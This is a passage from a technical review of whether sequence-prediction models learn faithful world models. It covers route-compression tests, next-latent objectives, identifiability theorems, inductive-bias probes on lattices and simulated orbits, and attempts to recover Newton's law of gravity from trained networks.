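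Beckmann and colleagues also dispute what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including 94 that failed the test, they could decode the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. When they kept the routes fixed but moved the destination further away, compression precision fell from 0.983 to 0.167, even though the decoded positions remained correct. A low score can therefore come from a long, unfamiliar continuation rather than from the model misjudging where the two routes ended. But interference does not fully explain the low scores, since reinforcing the correct position after every move raised compression precision only from 0.524 to 0.691.

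This defence applies only to the random-walk model. In the shortest-paths model, Beckmann and colleagues could decode 12.7 per cent of intersections with 90 per cent accuracy, and 17.1 per cent in the noisy version. Their probe for streets succeeded in less than a quarter of cases for both models. The earlier location probes scored 91 and 92 per cent for these models, but those averages give more weight to busy intersections, which may explain part of the difference. All three models almost always chose legal next turns, so their accuracy on that task could not distinguish the model with a faithful map from the two without one.

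### Changing what the model is trained to do

Since next-token training does not force a model to treat equivalent histories alike, several groups have added something to the training objective that might. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, require the transformer's final-layer activations to be predictable from one step to the next. If hₜ stands for those activations after t tokens, a small extra network p learns to compute

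ĥₜ₊₁ = p(hₜ, xₜ₊₁),

where xₜ₊₁ is the next token. Training penalises the difference between this forecast and the actual hₜ₊₁, as well as the usual errors in predicting tokens. The extra network is unnecessary once training ends.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are exact, hₜ contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. This is because hₜ gives the probabilities for the next token, hₜ and that token give hₜ₊₁, and these steps can be repeated to the end of the sequence. Histories with the same next-token probabilities but different futures must therefore have different final-layer activations, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. But the theorem allows hₜ to keep irrelevant details, so two routes to the same state could still produce different activations. The theorem alone therefore doesn't guarantee a good compression score.

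In Teoh and colleagues' experiment on random walks, compression precision was 0.71 with the new objective and 0.65 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. When three quarters of the turns were random detours, 95 per cent of the new model's routes were valid, compared with 85 per cent of the ordinary transformer's. Both compression scores are well above the original 0.50, but Teoh and colleagues used a narrower network, trained it for six passes through the data instead of one, and left out test journeys whose shortest route exceeded 50 steps. It is therefore fairer to compare the new objective with their own baseline, and it closed about a sixth of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Beckmann and colleagues retested both kinds of model and found a smaller improvement in compression precision, from 0.523 to 0.556, although their probe for streets improved from 81.9 to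 94.8 per cent.

The shortest-paths data have proved harder. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict eight tokens ahead and to keep those predictions consistent with the model's later activations. Compression precision rose from 0.108 to 0.143, and the share of valid routes with 1 per cent detours rose from 0.692 to 0.733, but distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. So far, the choice of training routes has mattered much more than the choice of objective.

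### Two models that almost agree

Linear identifiability also depends on exactness, because its proof assumes that the two models give identical probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, investigated pairs of models of the same form whose probabilities are only nearly identical. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one input x is

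Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)],

with the sum running over all outputs y, and averaged it over the inputs. This is a natural choice because lowering the usual training loss amounts to lowering the KL divergence between the data and the model.

Their theorem applies when the final-layer representation f(x) has M entries and there are at least M + 1 possible outputs. For any ε > 0, there are then two models whose average KL divergence is at most ε but whose representations are far from linearly related. A corollary extends this to training. If each input in a dataset has a single label, two models can both bring the loss as close to zero as one likes and still have final-layer representations that are not linearly related.

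The proof constructs such a pair of models. In the first, the output vectors g(y) all have length ρ and point in different directions, and each f(x) is closest in direction to the vector of its most probable label. The second model shuffles the same vectors among the labels, and each f(x) moves with its label. For some shuffles, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. As ρ grows, both models put almost all their probability on the same label for each input, so the divergence shrinks towards zero, while the f(x) in each model do not change. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated this and raised ρ from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the linear correlation between the two representations stayed close to zero.

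Near-perfect prediction leaves room for different internal concepts because it barely constrains how models treat unlikely labels. The proof for models with identical probabilities compares the logarithms of those probabilities, so a very unlikely label counts as much as a likely one. KL divergence, however, weights each difference in logarithms by the label's probability. Suppose one model gives a label a probability of 10⁻⁶ and another gives it 10⁻⁹. The logarithms differ by 6.9, yet the label adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence. Accuracy is even less sensitive to such differences, because it usually depends only on the most probable label.

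Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a stricter distance, which compares how the two models' log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels and takes the largest discrepancy. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of activations in the final layer and zero dissimilarity means that the representations match up to a linear map. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.0003 for a layer with 1,600 activations. The result also requires a somewhat stronger form of the diversity condition and that certain covariance matrices be invertible, and it excludes models in which two labels keep the same relative probability for every input.

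The paper also looks for mismatches in trained networks. Two classifiers of small photographs, identical except for their random starting points, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. In one, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. This resembles the shuffling in the proof, but the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, so they were not close predictors in the theorem's sense. In simpler synthetic tasks, wider networks were closer to each other by the stricter distance and had more similar representations. The theorem shows that mismatched pairs can exist, but training may produce them less often as networks get wider.

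## Did a transformer that predicts orbits learn Newton's law?

The compression and distinction tests compare the continuations that a model accepts, so they suit systems with legal and illegal moves, but a planet has no illegal moves. They also don't measure how well ideas carry over to new problems, which was an advantage of Newton's ideas over Kepler's. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict orbits almost perfectly, then gave it new problems about the same orbits to test whether its answers followed Newton's mechanics.

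### Ten million solar systems

The orbits came from simulated systems, each with one star and one to ten planets. Orbit sizes range from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The planets are so light compared with the star that the simulation leaves out their pulls on one another. Every planet therefore follows an exact ellipse, and no score for predicting positions could show whether a model had learned Kepler's rules or Newton's law.

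The researchers wrote each system as a sequence of 1,000 observations. The first token gives the interval between observations, either a week or six months, and the positions of all the bodies at each observation follow in order. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. They also tried continuous coordinates, which worked less well. The training set held 10 million systems, or 20 billion tokens. The transformer had 109 million parameters and went through the data 25 times.

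The transformer's R² on held-out systems was above 0.9999, but a high R² is easy to reach on this task. R² compares a model's squared error with the error of always guessing the average position, and planets do not move far between observations. Repeating a planet's last position gives a mean squared error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 7.5 × 10⁻² for guessing the average of its orbit, so even this method has an R² of about 0.998. The transformer's error was 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position. When it predicted 100 steps ahead from its own outputs, it still beat repeating the last position by a factor of about 1,000. The sizes of these errors suggest that the unit of length is 50 AU. If so, the typical one-step error was about half the width of a bin, and a model that can only choose between bins could hardly do much better.

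### How the inductive bias probe works

The probe starts from a theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996, described in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). Averaged over every possible way of labelling examples yes or no, any learner is right about exactly half of the examples it has not seen, because half of the possible labellings agree with whatever it answers for an unseen example. A learner can therefore beat chance on some tasks only by doing worse than chance on others. Learning still works in practice because real problems share a good deal of structure. A learner does well on them only if it has a suitable inductive bias, meaning that it favours the kinds of function that tend to occur.

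A pretrained network, together with a procedure for fine-tuning it, is a learner in this sense, and the probe examines its bias in four steps:

1. Choose a world model, which assigns a state φ(x) to every input x.
2. Invent a task by giving each state a random output, and label a small set of inputs, D, with the outputs of their states.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on D. The result is a function m̂(x; D) that gives an answer for any input x.
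4. Apply this function to inputs outside D, then return to step 2 and invent another task.

D has to be small because almost any network would learn the task with enough examples, whatever it favoured at the start. For systems with a finite number of states, Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks, each with 100 inputs labelled 0 or 1.

Two scores summarise the answers. R-IB, the inductive bias towards *respecting* state, measures whether inputs with the same state get the same answer:

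R-IB = the share of cases in which m̂(x; D) = m̂(x′; D), over all tasks and all pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′).

D-IB, the inductive bias towards *distinguishing* state, measures whether inputs with different states get different answers:

D-IB is the share of cases in which m̂(x; D) ≠ m̂(x′; D), over all tasks and all pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

For a small example, take walks along a row of five positions. Each walk starts at position 1, and the tokens are R for a step right, L for a step left and S for staying put. Walk A is RRL and walk B is SR, and both end at position 2. Walk C is RR, which ends at position 3. Suppose that five fine-tuned copies of a network give these answers:

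| Walk | Ends at | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A and B agree in four tasks out of five, so R-IB is 0.8. A and C also agree in four, and B and C in three, so walks with different end points agree in 70 per cent of cases and D-IB is 0.3. Despite the fairly high R-IB, there is little sign that the end point guided the network's answers, because A agrees with C as often as with B.

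A network that relied entirely on position would have a D-IB of only about 0.5 on this scale, because two positions receive the same random output half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. One way to do this is to replace R-IB with 2 × R-IB − 1 and D-IB with 2 × D-IB, which makes both scores in the example 0.6.

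A network needs to do well on both R-IB and D-IB, as with compression and distinction. A network that gave every distinct sequence its own arbitrary answer would have a near-perfect D-IB but an R-IB near zero.

### Keeping count along a line

The row of positions, which Vafa and colleagues call a lattice, is also the simplest system in the study. They varied its length from two positions to five. They trained a transformer and four other kinds of network (RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2) on 10 million tokens of random walks, in which every legal move was equally likely. A move is illegal if it would step off either end. The other four networks process a sequence one token at a time and carry forward a running summary, which suits a task that amounts to keeping count.

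MIT quotes Peter Chang, one of the study's authors, as saying that with two or three states "the model does have a pretty good inductive bias toward the actual state". The scores fell as the researchers added positions. With five positions they were as follows, where "from scratch" means that the researchers fine-tuned a network with random weights on the same tasks:

| Design | R-IB from scratch | R-IB pretrained | D-IB from scratch | D-IB pretrained |
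|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Mamba | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Pretraining raised R-IB in every design, so learning to predict the next move taught the networks something about position. The transformer came last on both measures after pretraining. Its D-IB was slightly lower than without pretraining, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

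These networks all scored 100 per cent on the study's measure of accuracy, the share of top predictions that are legal moves. That measure is very weak on a lattice, because staying put (S) is legal everywhere and a program that always predicted S would also score 100 per cent. The lattice results show how the probe behaves as a system grows, but they are poor evidence that excellent predictors lack the right states.

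The results suggest that the networks had instead learned to group positions partly by their legal moves. In a row of two or three positions, each position has its own set of legal moves, so the legal moves identify the position. In a row of four or more, the middle positions all allow the same three moves, and the next-token partition merges them. To test whether the networks merged them too, Vafa and colleagues split D-IB into two parts. For walks that ended at different positions, the transformer scored 0.71 when the legal moves differed and 0.63 when they were the same. The gap was wider for Mamba, at 0.93 and 0.76, and it appeared in all five designs.

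So the networks did tend to group positions by their legal moves. But two walks that end at the same position always have the same legal moves, so a network that relied only on this grouping would still have a perfect R-IB. The transformer's R-IB of 0.48 means its answers also depended on details of the walk that didn't affect where it ended.

### The probe applied to orbits

The state of a star and one planet consists of six numbers: two masses, two coordinates for their relative position and two for their relative velocity. Two inputs rarely share all six exactly, so for orbits Vafa and colleagues compared distances instead of checking whether answers were the same. They created 100 tasks in which the correct output was a weighted sum of the six numbers. For each task they drew 50 random sets of weights and kept the set whose outputs best preserved which states were close together and which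 were far apart. They then labelled one moment in each of 100 sequences and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on these labels.

For comparison they used an oracle, a simple learner that received the true states instead of the sequence of positions. They tried both a linear model and a very small neural network in this role, with similar results. The oracle shows how someone would fill in the missing answers by working from the state. For two inputs x and x′, let

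d(x, x′) = |m̂(x; D) − m̂(x′; D)|

be the distance between the transformer's answers, and let d₀(x, x′) be the distance between the oracle's answers. The researchers took 2,000 test inputs, sorted the pairs into 20 bands according to d₀, and averaged d within each band. If the transformer had extrapolated from the Newtonian state, the two distances would have risen together along a 45-degree line.

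The transformer did not learn Newton's law. It gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states. Vafa and colleagues got nearly the same result after training a second transformer only on pairs of bodies with comparable masses.

This version of the probe assumes more than the version for lattices, because it depends on how the state is written down. A sufficiently complete Keplerian description contains the same information as the Newtonian state, but a weighted sum of positions and velocities would be a complicated function of the Keplerian quantities. A network organised around ellipses might therefore do badly on these tasks even if it tracked everything needed to predict the orbit. The result is evidence against a Newtonian inductive bias, which the researchers set out to test, but it does not show that the network had lost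 the state altogether.

### Predicting the force

Vafa and colleagues then tested the transformer on force, the central quantity in Newton's theory. The size of the force on a planet is Gm₁m₂/r², which is easy to calculate from the state. They fine-tuned the transformer to output this force for the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at a random 1 per cent of the observations on each orbit. Its predictions for the remaining observations were poor.

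The labels contained enough information to predict the forces well. An oracle that was given no law of physics did so by finding the two labelled moments with the most similar states and basing its prediction on the forces there. It succeeded because it used the right measure of similarity between moments in an orbit, and the transformer's errors suggest that it extrapolated using a different one.

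Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) later measured errors of this kind in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained a transformer of the same size, with the same number of bins, and fine-tuned it on 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the direction of each predicted force by the cosine of its angle from the true force, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. Over eight planets, each sampled at two time intervals, the average was 0.337, the score if every predicted force pointed about 70 degrees away from the true one. Adding a training objective and measuring coordinates from the star raised the average to 0.544. However, they used only 100,000 systems, a hundredth as many as Vafa and colleagues, so this experiment is weaker evidence about what highly accurate predictors learn.

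### Five samples, five formulas

Poor predictions might still follow a recognisable law, perhaps a slightly wrong one. To find out, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which a computer searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. This time they fine-tuned the transformer to predict only the size of the force, on 9,000 systems with one planet each, and held back another 1,000 for testing.

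They had to deal with one complication first. A light planet follows the same orbit as a heavier one, so its mass, and therefore the force on it, cannot be worked out from its positions alone. The researchers solved this by adding the true force at two random moments of every test system to the training data. The masses do not change along an orbit, so if the force is F₀ at distance r₀, then at any other distance r it is

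F = F₀ (r₀ / r)².

Someone who knows the inverse-square law and can read distances from the sequence therefore needs only one labelled moment. The researchers made the test even easier by using only the 5,000 test moments whose states were closest to those in the training data.

The search program received the transformer's predictions along with the true values of m₁, m₂ and r. It could combine them by addition and multiplication and apply sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, with a limit of 20 on the size of a formula. Newton's law needs about half of that. The researchers ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions, which they call galaxies, and obtained these formulas:

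| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of the formulas resembles Newton's law. None contains both masses, and three leave out the distance. Distance is the only one of these quantities that changes along an orbit, so those three would give a planet the same force everywhere on its path. When the researchers applied the same procedure to the predictions of the oracle that looked up similar states, it returned the correct law for all five samples. The method can therefore recover the law from a learner that works from the state, even if the law was never written into that learner.

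Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had constructed a different law for each sample. But in the procedure their appendix describes, a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and only the choice of test moments varied. A search for a short formula also returns its best attempt even when no short formula fits well. Five unrelated formulas are therefore better evidence that the network's predictions followed no simple law than that they followed five strange ones.

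The researchers also ran a small experiment on three general-purpose language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text includes a great deal about physics. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit, with the size of the force given at ten of them, and had to predict it at the others. The prompt described the positions as those of a planet circling a sun but did not identify the other numbers as forces. Across five solar systems most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to find Newton's law, though the formulas it returned were simpler than those for the orbit transformer. Training on text about the law was evidently not enough for these models to recognise it in unlabelled numbers. The researchers could not fine-tune the models, so the experiment tested what they could infer from a prompt and was not a full inductive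 bias probe. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Heuristics in place of a law

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the orbit transformer behaves as if it had developed "task-specific heuristics that fail to generalize", meaning rules of thumb that work for predicting positions but are little help with anything else. The evidence that it fails to generalize is fairly strong, because the oracle did well on the same force labels. The evidence that it uses heuristics is less direct. On the lattice, the researchers identified a coarser grouping that the networks tended towards, but they did not find a specific rule that the orbit transformer used in place of Newton's. Liu and colleagues have since argued that the choice of bins and the length of history available to the transformer explain much of the failure.

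If the result stands, a transformer can predict positions about as well as its bins allow without Newtonian concepts guiding how it learns new tasks. The experiment does not settle whether the network computed something like a force while predicting positions, because the researchers examined only its answers after fine-tuning and did not look for forces in its activations.

In their summary for lay readers, the researchers say that foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) are so far "not capable" of moving from good predictions to accurate world models. Speaking to MIT, Vafa limited the question to what such models have done, rather than what they can or will do: "It's just, have they done it so far?" The experiments support this more modest version, since they cover a few model designs, trained in one way on a few systems.

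Vafa and colleagues also concede that their probe can only test a world model that somebody has already written down. A low score shows that a network's extrapolations do not follow the proposed states, but not which states, if any, they do follow. The researchers could test Newton's mechanics because physicists already had it, and the next-token partition on the lattice because they had thought of it. In a field such as protein folding or drug discovery, where people hope that a predictive model will uncover unknown structure, there may be no candidate to test. Vafa hopes that systems with known rules can serve as a test bed, and that a training method's success on them would justify some trust in it where the truth is unknown. This argument from analogy would depend on how closely the unknown system resembled the ones in the test bed.

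## Why did the orbit model miss the law of gravity?

Vafa and colleagues showed that their orbit transformer did not extrapolate as Newton's mechanics would, but they did not establish why. Liu and colleagues looked for the cause by examining the original network, then training new transformers on simpler orbits and varying the design. How positions enter the network and how many past positions it can use both mattered a great deal.

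### Seven thousand unrelated places

The orbit model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own embedding, the list of 768 numbers into which the transformer first converts that bin's token. Embeddings start out random and change during training. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but at first their embeddings were no more similar than those of bins at opposite edges of the solar system, so the network had to learn from the orbits which places are close together.

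The model learned the coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues searched the trained embeddings for the weighted sum that best reproduced the true coordinate, and its R² was about 0.86. If every coordinate bin counted equally, that would mean a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" because Newton's law depends on the distance between two bodies.

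That claim is too strong, because the network's forecasts were accurate to about half a bin, so it must have represented positions precisely in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be stored nonlinearly. The probe shows only that the embeddings lack a simple scale on which neighbouring bins have neighbouring values.

To find out when such a scale forms, they trained small transformers on sine waves. With D training tokens and V bins, the unexplained part of the coordinate followed

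1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33).

Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the unexplained part about 2.5 times larger, and doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times smaller. Longer embeddings hardly helped. Using 128 bins instead of 7,000 helped a lot, but across the original 100 AU each bin would be 0.8 AU wide, far too coarse for good forecasts.

The alternative is to drop the bins and feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This had worked less well for Vafa and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up when a network forecasts from its own outputs. Small mistakes grew until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Bins limit this growth by restricting the possible outputs. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict the true next position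 from a slightly wrong history. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins at every size of training set. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when data were plentiful, as in the original experiment.

Repairing the map and the forecasts did not produce Newton's law, however. That took a further change.

### Two past positions or a hundred

Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration at each moment. Over a short interval Δt, the planet's position r therefore changes according to

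r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²,

where a is the acceleration, or the force divided by the planet's mass. Anyone who knows how strongly the sun pulls needs only the last two positions to compute the next one. Liu and colleagues trained some transformers that could use only two past positions and others that could use up to 100. They then fitted linear probes for the force and for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse. The approximate R² values were:

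| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 means errors are about a third as large as the quantity's natural spread, while at 0.999 they are about 3 per cent of that spread. Histories of intermediate length gave intermediate results.

The Keplerian network, which used a long history of observations, predicted more accurately than the Newtonian one, so choosing between them by accuracy would have meant discarding the Newtonian network. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. In their units, a planet circling at distance 1 has a speed of 1, and observations are 0.2 time units apart. An error of 0.01 in each of two positions makes the velocity calculated from them wrong by about 7 per cent, and that error carries over into the forecast. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the noise.

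This pressure towards ellipses must have been even stronger in the original experiment, where half the sequences had weekly observations. At 10 AU from a star like the Sun, gravity bends a planet's path by about 0.00015 AU from one week to the next, which is a hundredth of the width of a bin. A method that estimated the force from the last few positions would have been almost unable to detect such a small bend.

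The two-position repair also wouldn't carry over directly to the original data. Every sun in Liu and colleagues' orbits has the same mass, but the stars in the original data range from half to five times the mass of the Sun. Two positions don't reveal how strongly a star pulls, so a network would need at least a third position. Liu and colleagues also supplied some of the physics themselves, because they chose a history of two positions knowing that Newton's law is a second-order equation, although they present their assumptions as simple and general.

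The force probe also needs careful reading. Rearranging the equation above gives

a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt².

A linear probe can recover the acceleration from any network whose activations hold the last two positions and a good forecast of the next, however the network made that forecast. The magnitude of the force was also decodable, at about 0.999, and this result is more than arithmetic because the magnitude is not a weighted sum of positions. But Liu and colleagues did not change the encoded force to see whether the forecasts would change, and they did not fine-tune the networks on new tasks. They showed that the force is easy to decode, which is the weakest of the four claims about a model's concepts.

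### Are ellipses a mistake?

The Keplerian network predicts orbits that were not in its training data, and the orbits in these simulations are exact ellipses because the planets don't pull on one another. Liu and colleagues therefore understate what the network does when they describe it as a curve-fitter that has effectively memorised its training distribution.

In the original experiment, ellipses have an even better claim. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation,

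M = E − e sin E,

where M increases steadily with time, e measures how elongated the ellipse is, and E fixes the planet's place on it. The equation follows from Newton's law, but a program that solves it doesn't have to compute a force. If a model's concepts should match the process that produced its data, ellipses match this process at least as well as forces do.

The ellipse is a correct model with a narrower scope. If a spacecraft in orbit briefly fires its engine, a step-by-step calculation is correct again once it has two positions from after the burn, because they reflect the new velocity. An ellipse fitted to the whole track would be wrong until it had enough new positions. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model needs the force to predict situations far outside its training data, but their experiments do not test this.

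### Does an orbit reveal the force?

A different objection concerns the force tests themselves. They may have asked for something that the orbits do not contain.

Suppose two planets follow circular orbits, each 1 AU from a star of one solar mass. Planet A has a millionth of the star's mass, and planet B has a thousandth, about as much as Jupiter. A planet's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, so its own mass cancels out and both planets accelerate at about 0.006 metres per second squared. They trace the same circle at almost the same speed. Planet B's year is about 4.4 hours shorter, which puts it ahead by less than a quarter of a bin after one orbit, and a star 0.1 per cent heavier would have the same effect. A physicist given only the binned positions could not tell which planet was which, even though the force on B is 1.2 × 10²⁵ newtons, a thousand times the 1.2 × 10²²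 newtons on A.

The objection doesn't apply to the test on our solar system, because Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1. This cancels the planet's mass, so the right answer depends only on where the star is. The transformer still did poorly. The search for a formula, however, used unscaled forces. The two true values supplied for each test orbit were enough in principle, but the transformer had to retain them through fine-tuning on thousands of systems. The oracle that outperformed it received the planet's mass directly, as part of the state, so the comparison was somewhat unfair.

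Vafa and colleagues' main reply was their second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses, with positions measured from each pair's centre of mass. The heavier body stays closer to the centre, so the distances reveal the ratio of the masses:

r₁ / r₂ = m₂ / m₁.

The period T and the semi-major axis a of the relative orbit (half its longest diameter) reveal their sum:

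G(m₁ + m₂) = 4π²a³ / T².

Both masses can therefore be recovered from the motion. The researchers also made the inductive bias probe easier by revealing two outputs on every test sequence, so the transformer had to predict only the rest. Its answers still did not follow the Newtonian state, and the formula search returned F ∝ m₁e^(−r). This formula is wrong, but it contains one of the masses and the force weakens with distance. Most of the earlier formulas lacked at least one of these features.

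The rerun meets the objection in principle, but it may have created a new difficulty because such light bodies move slowly. If two equal masses total 0.01 solar masses and are 20 AU apart, each moves only about a tenth of a bin in a week, so a weekly sequence may show little of the orbit. The direction of the force is a cleaner test because it does not depend on mass. Ordinary next-token training also did badly on this test in Christou and colleagues' smaller experiment.

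### Recovering the law with help from Newton

A network can lead to the law of gravity if its designers build in enough of the surrounding mechanics. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used 30 years of real solar-system data, which gave the positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons every half hour. Their model has one adjustable number for each of the 31 bodies. For every pair of bodies, a small neural network computes an interaction vector from their separation and their two numbers. The model then adds up the vectors acting on each body and divides the total by that body's number to get its acceleration.

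The model uses Newton's second law, with an adjustable number as the mass. It also applies an equal and opposite vector to the other body, which is Newton's third law. It receives only the separations between bodies, so their absolute locations cannot affect its output, and random rotations during training encourage it to treat all directions alike.

These constraints help determine how the force depends on mass. A body's observed acceleration does not depend on its own mass, so the force on it must be proportional to that mass, which then cancels when the force is divided by mass to give acceleration. Since the two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other, the force must also be proportional to the other body's mass. The main thing left to learn is how the force changes with distance.

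Lemos and colleagues then ran a formula search on the interaction function, and the best-scoring result was

**F** = −G m₁m₂ **r** / r³,

the inverse-square law written with directions. The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network from which it came. When they refitted the masses using the formula, the average error fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The worst estimates were for bodies that barely disturb their neighbours, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. Lemos and colleagues call these masses "unidentifiable", for the same reason that nobody could tell planet A from planet B.

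The law is therefore identifiable from orbits, given the right assumptions. The data helped too, since real planets and moons pull on one another, which makes it possible to infer masses that can't be inferred from isolated ellipses. Lemos and colleagues also looked for the law in a component they had designed to act as a force, whereas Vafa and colleagues had to look for it in the transformer's answers after fine-tuning. The success of Lemos and colleagues shows that a network can fill in a missing piece of classical mechanics, but it gives little reason to expect a general-purpose predictor to arrive at the whole framework unaided.

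### Forecasts and forces can improve separately

Christou and colleagues found that when they added physics to a transformer, its forecasts and its readiness to learn about forces often did not improve together. They kept the bins and next-token prediction but tried several additions. One group of networks also learned to output the force during training, and another learned to output angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit. Some used positions measured relative to the star. A temporal objective trained the network to predict its activations for a planet one step later from its current activations and the planet's next movement. A pairwise component computed a proposed next movement for each body from its separation from the other bodies and their relative motion.

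The table gives the mean squared error of forecasts 128 steps long, and the direction score (the average cosine) after fine-tuning on forces:

| Training | Forecast error (AU²) | Force direction (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction only | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| With force labels | 4.88 | 0.28 |
| With angular-momentum labels | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Relative positions and temporal objective | 0.14 | 0.54 |
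| Pairwise component | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The best forecaster had the lowest direction score. Training with force labels gave the worst forecasts and did not help the networks learn forces later. The forecast errors are averages of three training runs, which varied widely. One run produced most of the 1.08 in the top row, and the other two had errors below 0.2. The direction scores come from a single run. A fuller test, with five runs, used angular momentum labels. They cut the average forecast error from 0.86 to 0.14, but the direction score was 0.29 with or without them.

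The temporal objective with relative positions improved both measures. Its advantage in force direction persisted when Christou and colleagues made the orbits more elongated (0.51 against 0.31) or doubled the star's mass (0.41 against 0.27), without further fine-tuning. But when they added the temporal objective to the pairwise component, angular momentum drifted less while the forecast error more than doubled. A forecast may respect a conservation law and still put the planet in the wrong place, because a physical quantity can stay constant at the wrong value.

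They also tried to decode acceleration from four of these networks without fine-tuning. The errors were between 0.987 and 0.994, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. These networks forecast orbits fairly well but had almost no linearly decodable acceleration, unlike Liu and colleagues' networks, which had continuous coordinates and identical suns.

### A law learned from text

Language models can learn Newton's law from their training text, which states it. In 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed to apply it to Vafa and colleagues' unlabelled force values, although the calculation for the sample prompt is short. At position (−26.06, −7.01) the given value is 2.9077 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying it by the squared distance from the sun, 728.3, gives 0.02118. The next labelled position gives 0.02119. Because this product stays the same, dividing it by the squared distance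 at any other moment gives the missing value, but the models had to think of trying this.

That result is weak evidence about current models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code execution, solved 49 of them for under $3 each on average. Several of its answers looked wrong until the specialists found errors in their own solutions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that leading physics benchmarks were close to saturation when experts regraded them. Even on the 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics in *OpenProblemBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had a judged solve rate of 14 per cent.

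These models can use the laws of physics, but they did not have to infer them from raw trajectories. A network that predicts physics text lowers its loss by learning the formula for gravity, because the formula is part of the text, while one that predicts isolated orbits gains nothing from the formula if an ellipse predicts them equally well. Chandra and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems without web search, and they conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the research literature. Most of the problems test whether a model can derive results from known theory.

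The one problem that GPT-6 Astra missed reverses the task, giving a curve and asking for a differential equation that would produce it. None of the five systems tested solved it. This is only weak evidence of a general difficulty, since it is a single problem and its solution depends partly on wordplay. An agent that can run code could also apply a formula search like the one Lemos and colleagues used. A better test of inference from trajectories would use an invented force, such as one inversely proportional to distance to the power 2.6, so that the model could not recall the law from its training data.

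## Does a model trained on Othello moves represent the board?

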